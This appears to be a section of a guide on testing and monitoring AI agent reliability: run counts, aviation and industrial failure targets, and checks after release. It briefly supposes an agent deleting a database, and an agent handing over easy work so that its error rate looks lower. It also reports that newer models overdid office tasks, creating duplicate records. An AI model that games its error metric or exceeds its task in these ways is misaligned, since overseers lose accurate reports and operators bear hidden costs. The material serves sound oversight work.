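### How many runs a test needs

To show that an agent meets a requirement, a tester has to run it often enough to rule out luck. If the true success rate is *s*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *s*^*n*. The test gives 95% confidence when this chance is at most 5%, which requires:

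*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *s*

| Success rate to show | Runs needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

The number of failure-free runs needed to show that an agent is reliable enough is roughly three divided by the acceptable failure rate. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If a person needs four minutes to check each result, checking them all takes 200 hours.

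A good agent can easily fail such a test. One with a true success rate of 99.95%, half the acceptable failure rate, completes 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. An agent with a 99.99% success rate passes 74% of the time. The tester can allow one failure and extend the test to about 4,740 runs, which gives the same 95% confidence and lets the 99.99% agent pass 92% of the time. The tester has to choose the rule in advance, because adding runs after each failure until the result looks good no longer gives 95% confidence.

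The calculation assumes that each run is a new, random task from the agent's real work. Running 30 tasks 100 times each also gives 3,000 runs, but if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, only 30 of the results are independent. A perfect score would then support a claim of just over 90% success. By the same reasoning, it would support a claim of about 89% on the 26 airline tasks and 98% on GAIA's 165. Neither benchmark is large enough to support a claim of 99.9%, however often the tester repeats it. Repeated runs still help measure consistency, so a tester might run thousands of tasks once and a few hundred of them five times.

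Testing is impractical for the rarest and worst failures. A firm that runs an agent 20,000 times a year and accepts one deleted database in ten years needs a deletion rate below one in 200,000 runs. Showing this would take about 600,000 runs without a deletion. The firm can instead remove the agent's permission to delete the database, which takes a few minutes.

### Targets in aviation and industry

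Safety engineers use failure limits far lower than any agent test could verify. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The standard IEC 61508 defines four Safety Integrity Levels for industrial safety systems. The researchers give the strictest, SIL 4, as a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000, although the range usually quoted for systems that act only on demand is one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

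| | Limit | Unit | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Flight hour | Catastrophic failures |
| Industry, SIL 4 on demand | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Demand on the safety system | Dangerous failures |
| Agent with 99.9% success | 1 in 1,000 | Run | Any failure |

These limits aren't directly comparable, because they use different units and count different events. Suppose the agent makes ten runs an hour and one in 1,000 of its failures is catastrophic. It would then cause a catastrophe every 100,000 hours on average, which is 10,000 times as often as the aviation limit allows. If none of the agent's failures can be catastrophic, for example because it only books haircuts, the aviation limit is irrelevant.

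Aviation engineers classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and set a stricter limit for each worse class. This method is more useful to an agent's operator than aviation's specific numbers. For example, an operator could accept a badly formatted invoice in one run in 50 and a late payment in one in 1,000, and block any payment to an unknown account unless a person approves it.

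Verifying the aviation limit by flying would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Certification also depends on analysing how each part can fail and on flight software that behaves the same way every time. An agent built on a language model can't behave that predictably, so protection against its worst failures has to come mainly from ordinary software around it, such as spending limits, restricted permissions and backups.

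### Monitoring after release

A test measures an agent at one moment, on tasks the tester chose. Afterwards, the provider may update the model, a supplier may change a web page, and users may bring new kinds of requests. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals and assessing every change to the model, its instructions or its tools before release.

A newer model can do worse at a particular job even if it is better overall. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with two versions of its successor on 711 office tasks. The new models did better on most public tests of agents, but at matching reasoning settings GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 4 points lower on these tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra 7 to 9 points lower. They often found the right information and then did too much, for example by creating duplicate records. Toloka sells AI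 testing and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check the result. The result is still a good reason for a firm to keep its own set of tasks and test each update on them before accepting it.

Monitoring can also detect a decline that no announced change explains. Suppose an agent normally fails 1% of the time, and a clerk checks 100 random results a week and raises an alarm at four or more failures. False alarms will occur about once a year. If the failure rate triples to 3%, each weekly check has a 35% chance of raising the alarm, so the clerk will notice after about three weeks on average. At 20,000 refunds a year, three weeks at the higher rate means about 23 extra failures. That is a modest loss if each failure costs $50, but at $5,000 each the firm would need to detect the decline sooner, which it could do by checking more results.

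The sample has to be random. Complaints reveal only the failures that customers notice and mind, and a customer who receives too large a refund may not report it. Checking only low-confidence results misses the confident mistakes. The clerk should also check a sample of the hand-overs, because if the agent starts handing over easy work, its error rate will fall while its operator's costs rise.

Rabanser and colleagues also propose a shared record of incidents, modelled on aviation's, that lists the cause, severity and conditions of each failure. One firm may see a particular fault only once in five years, too rarely to recognise a pattern, but a hundred firms using the same model would together see it 20 times a year.

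Real use also provides evidence about individual users, which benchmarks lack. An operator can record how often each person corrects or reverses the agent's choices and look for people whose rate is far above average. Correcting the user models for those few people may do more good than improving the model for everyone.
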